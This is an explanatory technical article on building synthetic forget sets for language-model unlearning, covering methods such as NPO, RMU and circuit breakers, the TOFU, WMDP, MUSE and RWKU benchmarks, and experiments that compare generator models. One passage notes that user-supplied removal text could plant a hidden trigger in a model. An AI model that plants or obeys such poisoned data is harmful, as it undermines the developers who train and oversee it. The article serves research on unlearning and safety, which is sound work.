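# Generating synthetic data for machine unlearning in language models

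## Forget sets and why they are generated

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen information but keeps its other abilities. The idea grew out of privacy law, especially the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a person require an organisation to erase data about them. Deleting an entry from a database is routine, but a language model has no entry to delete because training spreads what it learns across billions of numerical parameters. Copyright lawsuits have since raised the same problem for books and news articles, and some safety researchers want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

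The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted text. That is far too expensive for a large model, so researchers look for a cheaper way to alter the existing model, called the target model. Most of them fine-tune it, which means training it briefly on selected text. The forget set is the text that represents the unwanted knowledge, and the retain set is the text that represents the abilities worth keeping. Research on unlearning methods has mostly taken the forget set as given, since a benchmark supplied one. Someone with a real unlearning request has to find a forget set or, as a few recent papers propose, have a language model write it.

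### The training objective and the retrained reference

Two of those papers, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, and Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, write the task in almost the same form:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\ell_{\text{unlearn}}(x;\theta)\right] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\right]$$

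$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. Each $\ell$ is a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the texts in a set. The left-hand term shrinks as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the right-hand term stays small if the model still does well on the retain set. Without the retain term the problem would be trivial, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything has, in a sense, forgotten the forget set.

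Xu and colleagues start from the classical definition, in which the forget set $D_f$ is part of the training corpus $D$ and $D_r$ is the remainder. Success is measured against the retrained reference, a fresh model trained on $D_r$ alone. This is the model that would have existed if the forget data had never been included. Exact unlearning must produce a model statistically identical to the reference. Approximate unlearning, the only kind anyone attempts with large language models, requires only that the model behave similarly to the reference on both $D_f$ and $D_r$.

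Zhu and colleagues define $D_f$ more loosely, as a dataset that approximates the subject the model should forget. This definition allows generated text because it does not require the text to come from the training corpus. But removing a generated passage from a corpus that never contained it leaves the corpus unchanged, so a generated forget set does not by itself determine a retrained reference model. The reference has to come from somewhere else, and outsiders rarely have the full training corpus of a large model. Benchmarks therefore work on a smaller scale. They fine-tune one model on a modest dataset, fine-tune another on the same dataset minus the forget part, and use the second as the standard.

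### Six unlearning methods

The methods differ mainly in what they put in place of $\ell_{\text{unlearn}}$.

Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its prediction error on a text. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed reversing the sign of the update to raise the error on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) that the model soon loses its general abilities and produces gibberish, because the error has no upper limit and the updates do not weaken on passages the model has already forgotten.

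Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model now gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. As the ratio approaches zero the loss flattens out at zero, and the push on that passage fades. In the limit of very small $\beta$ NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent, so one can think of it as gradient ascent with a brake.

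Representation misdirection (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and works on activations, the numbers that a layer inside the model computes as it reads a text. In the notation of *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), lightly simplified, its loss at one chosen layer is

$$\left\| M_{\theta}(x_f) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \beta \left\| M_{\theta}(x_r) - M_{\theta_0}(x_r) \right\|^2$$

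so that activations $M_\theta$ on forget text $x_f$ move towards a fixed random direction $u$, scaled by $c$, while activations on retain text $x_r$ stay near those of the original model $\theta_0$. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced an early form under the name CUT, which took its direction from the difference between prompts addressing the model as a novice and as an expert. In November 2026 *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counted RMU among the most widely used methods.

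*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation rerouting (RR) to interrupt a model in the middle of a harmful answer. RR drops RMU's random target, whose scale needs a lot of tuning, and instead penalises any positive cosine similarity between the new and original activations on forget text. This trains the new activations to be orthogonal to the original ones, while a second loss keeps activations on retain text close to their original values.

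*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) presents erasure of language memory (ELM), which uses the model as its own classifier. ELM compares the model's next-word probabilities after a prefix that presents the writer as an expert on the subject with those after a prefix that presents a novice. It then trains the model on forget text to favour words that are more likely after the novice prefix. The training changes only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the early layers. It also includes a retain loss, and smaller models need a further loss to keep their prose fluent.

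*OBLIVIATE* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025) suppresses individual words the most severely. It uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the distinctive words in the forget documents (names, places, events), sets the probability of those words to zero, and trains the target model to match the resulting probabilities. To limit the damage, it adds one loss that trains the model to imitate teacher models trained on related documents and another that keeps the model's predictions on Wikipedia text close to its original ones.

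All six methods access the unwanted knowledge only through the forget set. Li and colleagues warn that a badly specified forget distribution makes their method delete too little or too much. Zou and colleagues write that the quality of rerouting depends largely on how precisely the data elicit the targeted activations. The forget set does not have to contain every fact to be removed. Li and colleagues deliberately left their test questions out of training because they wanted forgetting to generalize from limited samples to a whole field. But if the forget set omits part of the subject, forgetting that part depends on this generalization, which no choice of loss function can guarantee.

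Researchers disagree about what the retain set should contain. Li and colleagues collected general biology papers and ordinary programming text to protect the neighbouring fields, then found that RMU's early form did better with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because closely related text retaught the model some of what it had lost. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, by contrast, expect text close in meaning to the forget set to make a good retain set, since that is where the accidental damage falls. OBLIVIATE combines the two approaches, matching every forget document with a similar one and a differently styled one, and adding encyclopedic text where the forget set touches on general knowledge.

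### Where the benchmarks got their data

In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a model forget Harry Potter, using the novels as training text. Four benchmarks followed in 2024, each with a different source of text.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids the problem by using invented facts. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, then fine-tuned models on all of them. Fine-tuning raised the overlap between the correct answers and those of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, from 0.36 to 0.98 on a scale to 1. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the rest. Since the fine-tuning data are the only source of the knowledge, training a reference model on the retained authors alone takes little compute. In a trial version with 50 authors and a plain prompt, most of the authors were born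 between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". The team fixed this by specifying each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in the prompt, and by taking title words from a database of real books. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed of the field. TOFU's forget set is machine-written, but it consists of facts that GPT-4 made up and the experimenters then taught to a model, whereas a forget set generated for a real request has to express what the target model already knows.

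The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests real knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the whole set cost more than $200,000. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, but the public release has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). The questions serve only as a test, and the forget sets were collected separately. For biosecurity, the team gathered the research papers used as sources for the questions from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by keyword and kept the passages that a language model rated at least 9 on a scale of 0 to 10. They supplied no forget set for chemistry because they were unsure that the gain would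 justify the loss of general ability. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses these corpora as its forget set, with WikiText as the retain set.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses original text for its two forget sets, the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles published after August 2023. The news set has 0.8 million tokens, the word fragments that models read. The paper's tables disagree on the size of the books set, with one giving 3.3 million tokens and another 1.1 million. GPT-4 wrote questions and answers from excerpts so that the benchmark can test for knowledge as well as copied sentences. The benchmark compares unlearned models with a model retrained without the forget set. The retain set for the books, which a model should still know after unlearning them, comes from a fan-written Harry Potter encyclopedia. That is a curious choice, since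 a fan encyclopedia restates much of what the novels say.

*RWKU* (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning; Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) provides no text to train on. It supplies only the original model and the names of 200 famous people, chosen by how often readers open their Wikipedia pages. The benchmark also contains 13,131 items about these people, which the paper calls a "forget set", though they are for testing and not for training. GPT-4 drafted the items from Wikipedia passages, and the team kept only those that an open model could answer, then checked them by hand. For training, Jin and colleagues suggest that the original model first write texts about the person, which would serve as a generated forget set for existing unlearning methods.

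### Why curated data runs short

Maini and colleagues divide real-world unlearning into two challenges, finding a forget set and then running an effective method on it, and say that TOFU addresses only the second. Finding a forget set has proved hard for several reasons, the most obvious being cost. Zhu and colleagues cite WMDP for the claim that curating one may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. This stretches the source somewhat, because WMDP's $200,000 paid for its test questions, not for the papers and code in its forget sets. The two costs are hard to separate, however, at least in biosecurity, where the choice of papers came out of the experts' work on the questions.

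A harder problem is that the work must be repeated for each new subject. To build WMDP's forget sets, the team had to decide which threats mattered, divide them into subfields, find good databases for each and filter the contents. This doesn't help someone who wants to remove a different subject. PubMed, for example, is of no use for a series of novels. Less laborious collection is possible, but Zhu and colleagues tested one cybersecurity set that its makers had scraped and filtered by length or keyword, and found that it badly damaged the models' general abilities. Lee and colleagues note that the GDPR gives 30 days to meet an erasure request and that requests keep arriving. It would be hard to assemble a panel of experts for each one in that time.

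Sometimes the right text exists, but the person doing the unlearning cannot obtain it. Most developers of open models do not publish their training corpora, so outsiders cannot look up which documents taught the model a given fact. Jin and colleagues argue that even with the corpus, the search would be hopeless for anything well known, because the model may have learned it from many scattered passages. An owner who wants a text removed from a model also has little reason to hand over another copy for training. Jin and colleagues use the term "secondary leakage" for the risk that sensitive material passes through the pipeline again during its removal. The pipeline of Zhu and colleagues needs only the name of a subject, such as "Harry Potter", and no access to the books.

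Preventing leakage is a weaker reason to generate forget sets than the others. The owner does not have to supply the original text, but a model that has memorised a private address can still write it into the forget set. Whoever generates the data must therefore guard it as carefully as the original.

### Domains, instances and the ideal forget set

The amount of text an unlearning request calls for depends on the kind of request. Xu and colleagues, in *From Domains to Instances*, distinguish two kinds. Domain-level unlearning removes knowledge of a whole subject, such as the Harry Potter novels, whose contents nobody can list in full. Instance-level unlearning removes specific statements, such as "Ron is 16 years old." The distinction depends on whether the content to be forgotten can be listed, so Xu and colleagues treat TOFU, whose forget set is a finite list of questions and answers,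 as an instance-level task. Maini and colleagues, who introduced TOFU, had called it entity-level because the model should forget everything about a person, and used "instance level" for forgetting the answer to a single question.

For either kind, Xu and colleagues distinguish a real forget set from an ideal one. The real set contains only text from the training corpus. For a domain it is

$$D_f^{\text{real}} = \{\,x \in D \mid \phi(x) = q_{\text{dom}}\,\}$$

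where $\phi$ is a function that assigns each passage to a subject and $q_{\text{dom}}$ is the subject of the request. For an instance the condition becomes $x = q_{\text{inst}}$, the exact statement. The ideal set adds whatever carries the same information in other words:

$$D_f^{\text{ideal}} = D_f^{\text{real}} \,\cup\, \{\,x' \notin D \mid \exists\, x \in D_f^{\text{real}},\; x' \sim x\,\}$$

with $x' \sim x$ meaning that $x'$ is a paraphrase of $x$ or follows from it. The reason for the addition is practical. A model can learn to suppress the wording it saw in the forget set and still give the fact away when someone asks in different words, and TOFU's fixed question format makes this easy to miss. A generated forget set is then an attempt to approximate the ideal set.

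Taken literally, the instance-level version can leave a statement of the fact out of both sets. Suppose the request is to forget "Ron is 16 years old", and another document in the corpus says "Ron had turned sixteen". The second sentence is not identical to the request, so it is not in the real set. It occurs in the corpus, so the condition $x' \notin D$ excludes it from the ideal set too. Xu and colleagues presumably do not intend this, and their procedure for building the data avoids it by taking the statement together with any variants the model can produce, even if those variants occur elsewhere in the corpus. Even so, a reference model retrained without the exact sentence could learn Ron's age from the other document, and an unlearned model that matched it perfectly would know his age too. Matching the reference ensures that the fact is lost only when the real set contains every source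 of the fact, as it does by construction in TOFU.

The relation $\sim$ is also vaguer than the notation suggests. If Ron is 16, he is under 20, but a model might equally well infer that he is under 20 from his being at school. The definition does not settle whether the model must forget this too, or where to stop. Nobody could list the ideal set in full, so it is best treated as something to work towards. The set also does not show which of its sentences the target model has learned. A mismatch between the forget set and what the model has learned is called forget-set misalignment, and it is one reason why it matters who writes the data.

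### The sequence of steps

To make a model forget the Harry Potter novels, developers first choose the generator, the model that will write the forget set, which may be the target model itself. They then list the seeds, which are the characters, places and plot events that later prompts will name one at a time. The generator uses these to write questions, answers and passages. Developers next use adversarial prompts or filters designed to bring out implicit knowledge, which a model holds but does not show when asked about it directly. Before training, they check whether the collected text keeps to the subject and varies enough to cover it. Finally, they apply an unlearning method to the forget set and a retain set together, and test whether the model has lost the knowledge and what else it has lost. An instance-level request takes less preparation, because the statements to be forgotten already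 serve as seeds and the generator only has to rephrase them.

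## Choosing the model that writes the data

The generator can be the target model itself, a stronger external model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, or a peer (another open model of about the target's size). Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for their main experiments and tried the other two afterwards. Xu and colleagues built BiForget, a pipeline in which the target model writes all the data. An external model, GPT-5, only drafts the prompt templates, once and in advance.

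The main argument for having the target model write the data is that different models know different things. Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reveal and Release* that text from other sources can miss part of what the target model knows and include material it never learned. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked two Meta models about the singer Taylor Swift, and Llama-3-8B repeatedly mentioned her full name, Taylor Alison Swift, while Llama-2-7B did not. Models also differ in what they memorize word for word. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tested which songs and books a model could continue verbatim, and had to make a separate list for each model.

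An external generator is of little use for private facts, because it probably wasn't trained on a private person's address or the biography of one of TOFU's invented authors. It can rephrase such facts if someone supplies them, but it can't be used to determine which of them the target model has learned.

Li and colleagues add a security argument for MAGE, their pipeline in which the target model writes the data. If the person who requests removal also supplies the text, the provider has to check that the text concerns only that person. It might contain someone else's data, or phrases that plant a hidden trigger in the model. A name is easier to check. This is a good reason not to accept text from users, but it doesn't favor the target model over an external generator, which also needs only a name.

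A stronger model usually has broader knowledge of a public subject and follows elaborate instructions more reliably, and developers can reuse its output for several target models. Its output may also include facts that the target learned but would not generate unless asked directly. However, it will also include facts the target never learned, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. A peer model is cheap to run, but it lacks both the stronger model's breadth and the target's own knowledge. Its main use so far has been as a control in experiments. If matching the target's knowledge matters most, a peer's data should work less well than the target's own.

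### Forget-set misalignment

In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) test how much such a match matters. They chose 20 of the 200 fictitious authors in TOFU as targets and used 15 of the question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten of the 15, together with every pair about the other 180 authors. The unlearning request covered five of the ten pairs learned about each target. A second version of the request added the five pairs that the model had never seen.

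The team then ran gradient ascent on the requested facts without a retain set to limit the damage. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer before unlearning and after 60 steps.

| Facts tested | Before | Request holds only learned facts | Request adds never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested and learned | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but omitted, same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
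| Unrelated authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

When the request contained only learned facts, the score for the omitted facts fell to 0.624, hardly further than the score for facts about people unrelated to the request. Forgetting half of what the model knew about an author had almost no effect on the other half beyond the general damage. Kim and colleagues call this failure Under Unlearning. It suggests that a request covering only a few facts about a person may not remove the rest.

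They call the opposite failure Out-of-Knowledge Unlearning. Adding the never-learned facts lowered the score for the unrelated authors from 0.658 to 0.412 and barely changed the score for the requested facts. At step 48 of the run with the added facts, the unrelated authors had already dropped to 0.435, although the requested facts were still at 0.350, higher than at the end of the first run. The lower score for the unrelated authors therefore can't be explained by the second run having gone further.

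The harm looks milder in the answers the model writes. For unrelated authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.640 after the first run and 0.609 after the second. The never-learned facts greatly lowered the model's confidence in its answers but didn't change the answers much.

### Why an update spreads to other facts

A short calculation shows where the damage comes from. Let $\mathcal{L}_D(\theta)$ be the model's average loss on a set of answers $D$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives them, and let $g_D = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_D(\theta)$ be the gradient of that loss. The gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. One step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the parameters to

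$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F$$

For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the loss on any other set $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}_D(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_D(\theta) + \langle \theta' - \theta,\; g_D \rangle$$

Since $\theta' - \theta = \eta\, g_F$, the change in loss is

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_F(D) \approx \eta\, \langle g_F,\, g_D \rangle$$

The effect of the update on other data is therefore an inner product of two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, making the model worse on $F$ also makes it worse on $D$. If they are perpendicular, performance on $D$ doesn't change, and if they point in opposite directions, it improves.

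Write $L{+}$ for the requested learned facts, $L{-}$ for the omitted ones, $N{+}$ for the never-learned ones and $R$ for the unrelated authors. To see whether forgetting spreads within an author, Kim and colleagues subtract the general damage from the effect on the omitted facts:

$$\eta\left(\langle g_{L+},\, g_{L-}\rangle - \langle g_{L+},\, g_{R}\rangle\right)$$

This quantity stayed near zero throughout the run, while the corresponding quantity for the requested facts, $\eta(\|g_{L+}\|^2 - \langle g_{L+}, g_R\rangle)$, rose sharply. The gradients for two facts about the same author are no more closely related than the gradients for facts about two different authors.

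When the request mixes learned and never-learned facts in equal numbers, its gradient is the average of the two, and the damage to unrelated authors splits in the same way:

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_F(R) \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{L+},\, g_R\rangle + \frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{N+},\, g_R\rangle$$

The second term was far larger at every step. Kim and colleagues explain that the gradient on a never-learned fact has no specific memory to act on, so it pushes against whatever the model uses to answer questions of that kind. The size of the gradient probably contributes too, because the gradient of this loss is small when the model gives the right answer a probability near 1, as it did for the learned facts, and larger when that probability is low.

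The approximation covers only one small step, so the team recomputed the gradients at every step and also measured the final damage directly. They analyzed only gradient ascent. The weight that slows updates in negative preference optimization would not help at the start, because it depends on a probability ratio that equals 1 before training for both learned and never-learned facts.

### Does asking the target model solve the problem?

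Using the target model as generator doesn't guarantee that the generated data will match the fine-tuning data. Kim and colleagues compared three ways of eliciting facts about the 20 authors and checked the results against the facts used in fine-tuning. With a plain request to recall everything about an author, 91% of the facts the model returned were not in the training data. The figure was 68% with prompts from the RWKU benchmark and 54% with CONFS, the team's own method, which questions the model repeatedly and discards inconsistent answers. The damage from unlearning followed the same order, with the loss on the other authors rising from 0.45 by 3.53, 0.31 and 0.11 respectively.

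These percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because the matching was strict. A generated pair that places an author in Dhaka does not count as a match for a training fact that he was born there. The unmatched statements also include errors that the model makes consistently, which the team keeps because the model would repeat them to a user.

Misalignment also explains only part of the damage. In the same paper's main experiment, gradient ascent on TOFU's original questions, which match the model's training exactly, cut the answer probability for retained authors from 0.989 to 0.331. With the CONFS set, it fell only to 0.621. The original questions removed only slightly more of the target knowledge, despite the extra damage. They resemble the questions about retained authors in wording and format, which may be why the damage spread. Jha and colleagues ran a similar check on song lyrics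 and books, building a forget set from the passages they would later test. Unlearning suppressed those passages almost completely, but it also suppressed works that nobody had asked to remove, and some models lost general ability.

False statements may matter less than Kim and colleagues' result suggests. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 mark each item in MAGE's forget set as correct or incorrect, then built mixtures ranging from all false to all true. Gradient ascent gave nearly the same results on every mixture. Both findings could hold if the effect depends on whether the target model would produce a statement rather than on whether the statement is true. MAGE's false items came from the target model, so it was presumably likely to produce them, whereas the never-learned facts in Kim and colleagues' experiment came from GPT-4. However, the plain recall request also drew its errors from a model's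 own memory, and it did the most harm of the three. Gradient ascent on MAGE's full set removed only about a fifth of the target knowledge, so a more aggressive run might have shown a difference between the mixtures.

### The Wasserstein argument for the target model

Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to prefer the target model. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of the training text that the model should forget, and $q$ the distribution of the text that a generator writes. The ideal update would follow the average gradient over $p_f$, but only the average over $q$ is available:

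$$g_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_f}\left[\nabla_\theta \ell(x)\right], \qquad g(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\nabla_\theta \ell(x)\right]$$

They assume that similar texts have similar gradients. Formally, the gradients of two texts differ by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the texts. Now pair each generated text with a text from the forget distribution. The gap between the two average gradients can't exceed $L$ times the average distance within the pairs. This holds for every possible pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance. That smallest average is the 1-Wasserstein distance $W_1$, so

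$$\left\| g(q) - g_f \right\| \le L\, W_1(q, p_f)$$

The bound is sound, given the assumption. Xu and colleagues then compare text from the target model, $q_M$, with text from an external teacher model, $q_T$, and propose that

$$W_1(q_M, p_f) \le W_1(q_T, p_f)$$

From this they conclude that the target model's text also gives the smaller gradient error:

$$\left\| g(q_M) - g_f \right\| \le \left\| g(q_T) - g_f \right\|$$

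Neither of these last two lines follows from the bound. Xu and colleagues assume the comparison of distances, reasoning that the target model trained on the data and the teacher did not. That may be true of a private dataset, but the teacher has very likely seen much of the text of a famous series of novels. Also, a two- or three-sentence answer to a question about Dumbledore does not read like the novels, whichever model writes it.

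Even if the comparison of distances were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a smaller upper bound does not mean a smaller error. Suppose that each text is a point on a line, that its gradient equals its position, and that all the forget text is at 0. If the target model writes all its text at 1, its Wasserstein distance from the forget text and its gradient error are both 1. If the teacher writes half its text at −2 and half at 2, its distance is 2, but the gradients of the two halves cancel and its error is 0. Real gradients have billions of dimensions and will not cancel so neatly, but the argument does not rule out partial cancellation.

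Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the argument also requires the text to be forgotten to be clearly separable from the rest. It covers only the gradient at the original parameters, so it describes only the start of unlearning. The argument makes the target model a plausible choice, but only experiments can show whether it is a better one.

### Experiments that compare generators

Xu and colleagues tested their claim on Harry Potter with three generators. They measured each dataset's centroid distance, which is how far its text lies from the subject's name on a map of text meanings. The target model had the lowest, and therefore best, score at 14.94, followed by Llama-3-8B at 18.01 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B at 19.74.

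The result only weakly supports the claim. The target model's own score varied with a standard deviation of 2.76 across five random seeds, so its lead over Llama-3 is only slightly more than one standard deviation. The test also favoured the claim, because this target model had trained on the novels themselves. More seriously, the novels score 36.44 on the same measure, worse than all three generated sets. If the measure captured closeness to the text the model should forget, the novels should score best. Text scores better when it keeps mentioning the subject by name, which a summary does more often than a novel. Xu and colleagues also did not run unlearning on the three sets to see which one worked.

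Zhu and colleagues had three models write textbook-style data, then applied unlearning to two of those models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with representation rerouting (RR). The scores measure unlearning utility, the average of the relative fall in target knowledge and the relative change in general ability. Higher is better.

| Model that wrote the data | Biosecurity, Mistral as target | Biosecurity, Llama-3 as target | Harry Potter, Mistral as target | Harry Potter, Llama-3 as target |
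|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.52 | 21.39 | 32.62 | 33.41 |
| Mistral | 28.95 | 18.07 | 32.36 | 34.06 |
| Llama-3 | 12.68 | 12.68 | 32.33 | 33.95 |

On biosecurity, Mistral did much better with its own data than with GPT-4o-mini's. About half of the improvement came from less damage to general ability and the rest from stronger forgetting. Llama-3 did much worse with its own data than with GPT-4o-mini's. It also did worse with its own data than with Mistral's, the opposite of what a pure alignment theory predicts.

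Mistral's data still shows a slight alignment effect, scoring almost 11 points higher on Mistral than on Llama-3. GPT-4o-mini's and Llama-3's data each worked about equally well on both targets. But the generator's quality mattered at least as much, since Llama-3's data came last for both targets. These results cover a single unlearning method and have no error bars, so a difference of a few points may mean nothing.

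It is unclear why Llama-3 wrote such poor biosecurity data. Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the reason, since before unlearning it answered 71.0% of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly, against Mistral's 67.5%. One possibility is that its safety training made it write blandly about a sensitive subject. This would fit the Harry Potter results, where the subject was not sensitive and Llama-3's data worked as well as the other models' data. Zhu and colleagues do not test this explanation, and the Harry Potter scores are weak evidence for it because all six runs pushed accuracy on the four-choice test to between 24% and 27%. That is about the level of guessing, so a better forget set could hardly have produced a lower score.

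In the MAGE experiments, the target model wrote both the most and the least effective unlearning sets. Li and colleagues unlearned eight famous people from Llama-2-7B-Chat, using two sets from the target model and two that GPT-4 or GPT-4o had written from Wikipedia. Before unlearning, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.678. With negative preference optimization, it fell to 0.330 on MAGE's set, 0.369 on GPT-4o's and 0.640 on GPT-4's. The other target-model set came from DirectQA, a simpler method that asks the model for questions and answers about the person and keeps those it can verify. Its score was 0.684, slightly above the starting value, so by this measure the model had forgotten nothing.

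The same model wrote both the best and the worst datasets, so how the model was prompted mattered more than which model was used. MAGE's data produced strong forgetting, but it also damaged knowledge the model should have kept. The score for related people and facts fell from 0.690 to 0.404, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, fell from 0.406 to 0.166. DirectQA's data did little harm because it had little effect overall.

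Xie and colleagues report a clearer advantage for self-generated data, though they removed a behaviour rather than knowledge. They trained Llama-3-8B to stop producing toxic text. On the harder prompts, its toxicity score fell from 0.731 to 0.305 with data it had written itself and to 0.448 with external data. The self-generated data also did less damage to its ordinary prose. But the run with external data subtracted learned weights once, while the run with self-generated data alternated between removing the behaviour and repairing the model. The improvement could therefore come from the data, the method or both.

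Reusing one forget set for several models is also risky. Jha and colleagues used the same search procedure to find forget text for six models, then unlearned each with a variant of negative preference optimization. The number of passages that Olmo-3-32B could recite fell by 43.1%, while the number for the smaller Olmo-3-7B fell by 1.0%. The requested works differed between models, so the gap may not be due to the models alone, but success with one model does not guarantee success with another.

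### When the target model knows little

Xu and colleagues found that BiForget worked less well for cybersecurity than for biosecurity. Their target model, Llama-3-8B, correctly answered 47% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions and 71% of its biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. The cybersecurity data it wrote was much further from the subject than WMDP's own forget set, with a centroid distance of 49.37 compared with 9.00. Unlearning was also weaker with the model's data. Accuracy after erasure of language memory (ELM) was 33.9% using that data and 27.1% using WMDP's. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model's limited knowledge of the subject restricted what it could write.

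A generator has to produce topics and specific details about each one. If it has learned few specifics, it lists broad headings and fills them with definitions. One passage in the BiForget data describes vulnerabilities as "the holes in the digital armor of an organization" and continues in the same style. Training on such text teaches the model to forget introductory vocabulary, which is mostly worth keeping, and hardly affects the details that the unlearning request was about. A generator that has learned few facts also tends to make them up, and these made-up facts can act like the never-learned facts in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

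Poor data can leave knowledge behind even in a model that seems to have little to forget, because recognising a correct answer is easier than producing it unprompted. A model that scores 47% on a four-choice test knows a fair amount, but much of it may never appear when the model writes freely. Such knowledge stays out of the forget set and may well survive unlearning, as the omitted facts about TOFU's authors showed.

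Weak knowledge does not fully explain these results. In cybersecurity, GPT-4o-mini, the external generator, did worse than the supposedly weak target model. Its textbook was even further from the subject, at a distance of 63.43, and using it with ELM left accuracy at 45.3%, barely below the starting point. The subject or the style of the textbook data may be part of the problem. Llama-3 also did poorly in biosecurity, where it knew more than Mistral, which suggests that a model can know a subject well and still write poor data about it.

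Xu and colleagues suggest putting a few examples from the subject into the prompt, which takes some human work for each new subject. Developers can also divide the job between two models. In CONFS, the target model supplies the facts, and GPT-4o only sorts them and turns them into questions. Kim and colleagues found that much smaller models could do the sorting nearly as well. Agreement with the original training facts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.402 with GPT-4o, 0.382 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.373 with Llama-3.1-8B. For a subject that is poorly represented in the target model, it may be more useful to have a stronger model list the topics and the target model answer questions about them. The forget set would then contain only the target model's output, but it could include topics that the target model would not have listed.

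## Listing the entities and subtopics to cover

If a developer asks a language model for facts about Harry Potter a thousand times, most of the answers will concern the same few things. If the model mentions Hogwarts in half of its answers, Hogwarts will come up about 500 times. If it mentions a minor character in one answer out of a thousand, there is a 37% chance that the character will never appear, since $(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$. Putting the character's name in the prompt takes fewer queries but requires a list of names, so developers draw up the seeds before generating any data. Facts that no seed leads to will probably stay in the model, as Kim and colleagues found with the omitted facts about TOFU's fictitious authors.

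As a baseline, Zhu and colleagues built a forget set from a very short list of subtopics. GPT-4o-mini named five subdomains of biosecurity, then wrote 20,000 short facts in response to prompts that each asked for a "non-repetitive key fact". That instruction can't do much if the model answers each prompt without seeing its earlier answers. Across two target models and three unlearning methods, this set had an average unlearning utility of 8.7, compared with 17.8 for the team's full textbook method. The sets differ in form as well as in their lists, since the baseline consists of single facts and the textbook set consists of the 20,000 longest sentences from generated chapters.

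Direct questions about a person give similarly narrow results. Li and colleagues compared the output of DirectQA, which relies on such questions, with TOFU's author profiles. They found correct birthplaces and parents' jobs, but no correct birth years, genres, awards or book titles.

### The textbook hierarchy

Zhu and colleagues' textbook method divides the subject in stages. One prompt asks GPT-4o-mini for ten subdomains. For each subdomain, the model then writes bullet points for four audiences: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. Each bullet point covers a concept or an application and becomes the seed for several chapters. With 20 bullet points for every pair of subdomain and audience, the arithmetic is

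$$10 \times 4 \times 20 = 800 \text{ bullet points}, \qquad 800 \times 5 = 4{,}000 \text{ chapters}$$

The list takes one prompt for the subdomains and 40 for the bullet points, while the chapters take thousands. Anyone who reuses the published prompts has to add the number 20 to the bullet-point prompt, because its wording is "a set of bullet points", with no number.

Writing bullet points for different audience levels varies both their vocabulary and their depth. In a Harry Potter textbook, for example, one subdomain might be potions. A bullet point for elementary school students could say that Polyjuice Potion makes the drinker look like someone else, and one for PhD students could cover the wizarding laws on dangerous potions.

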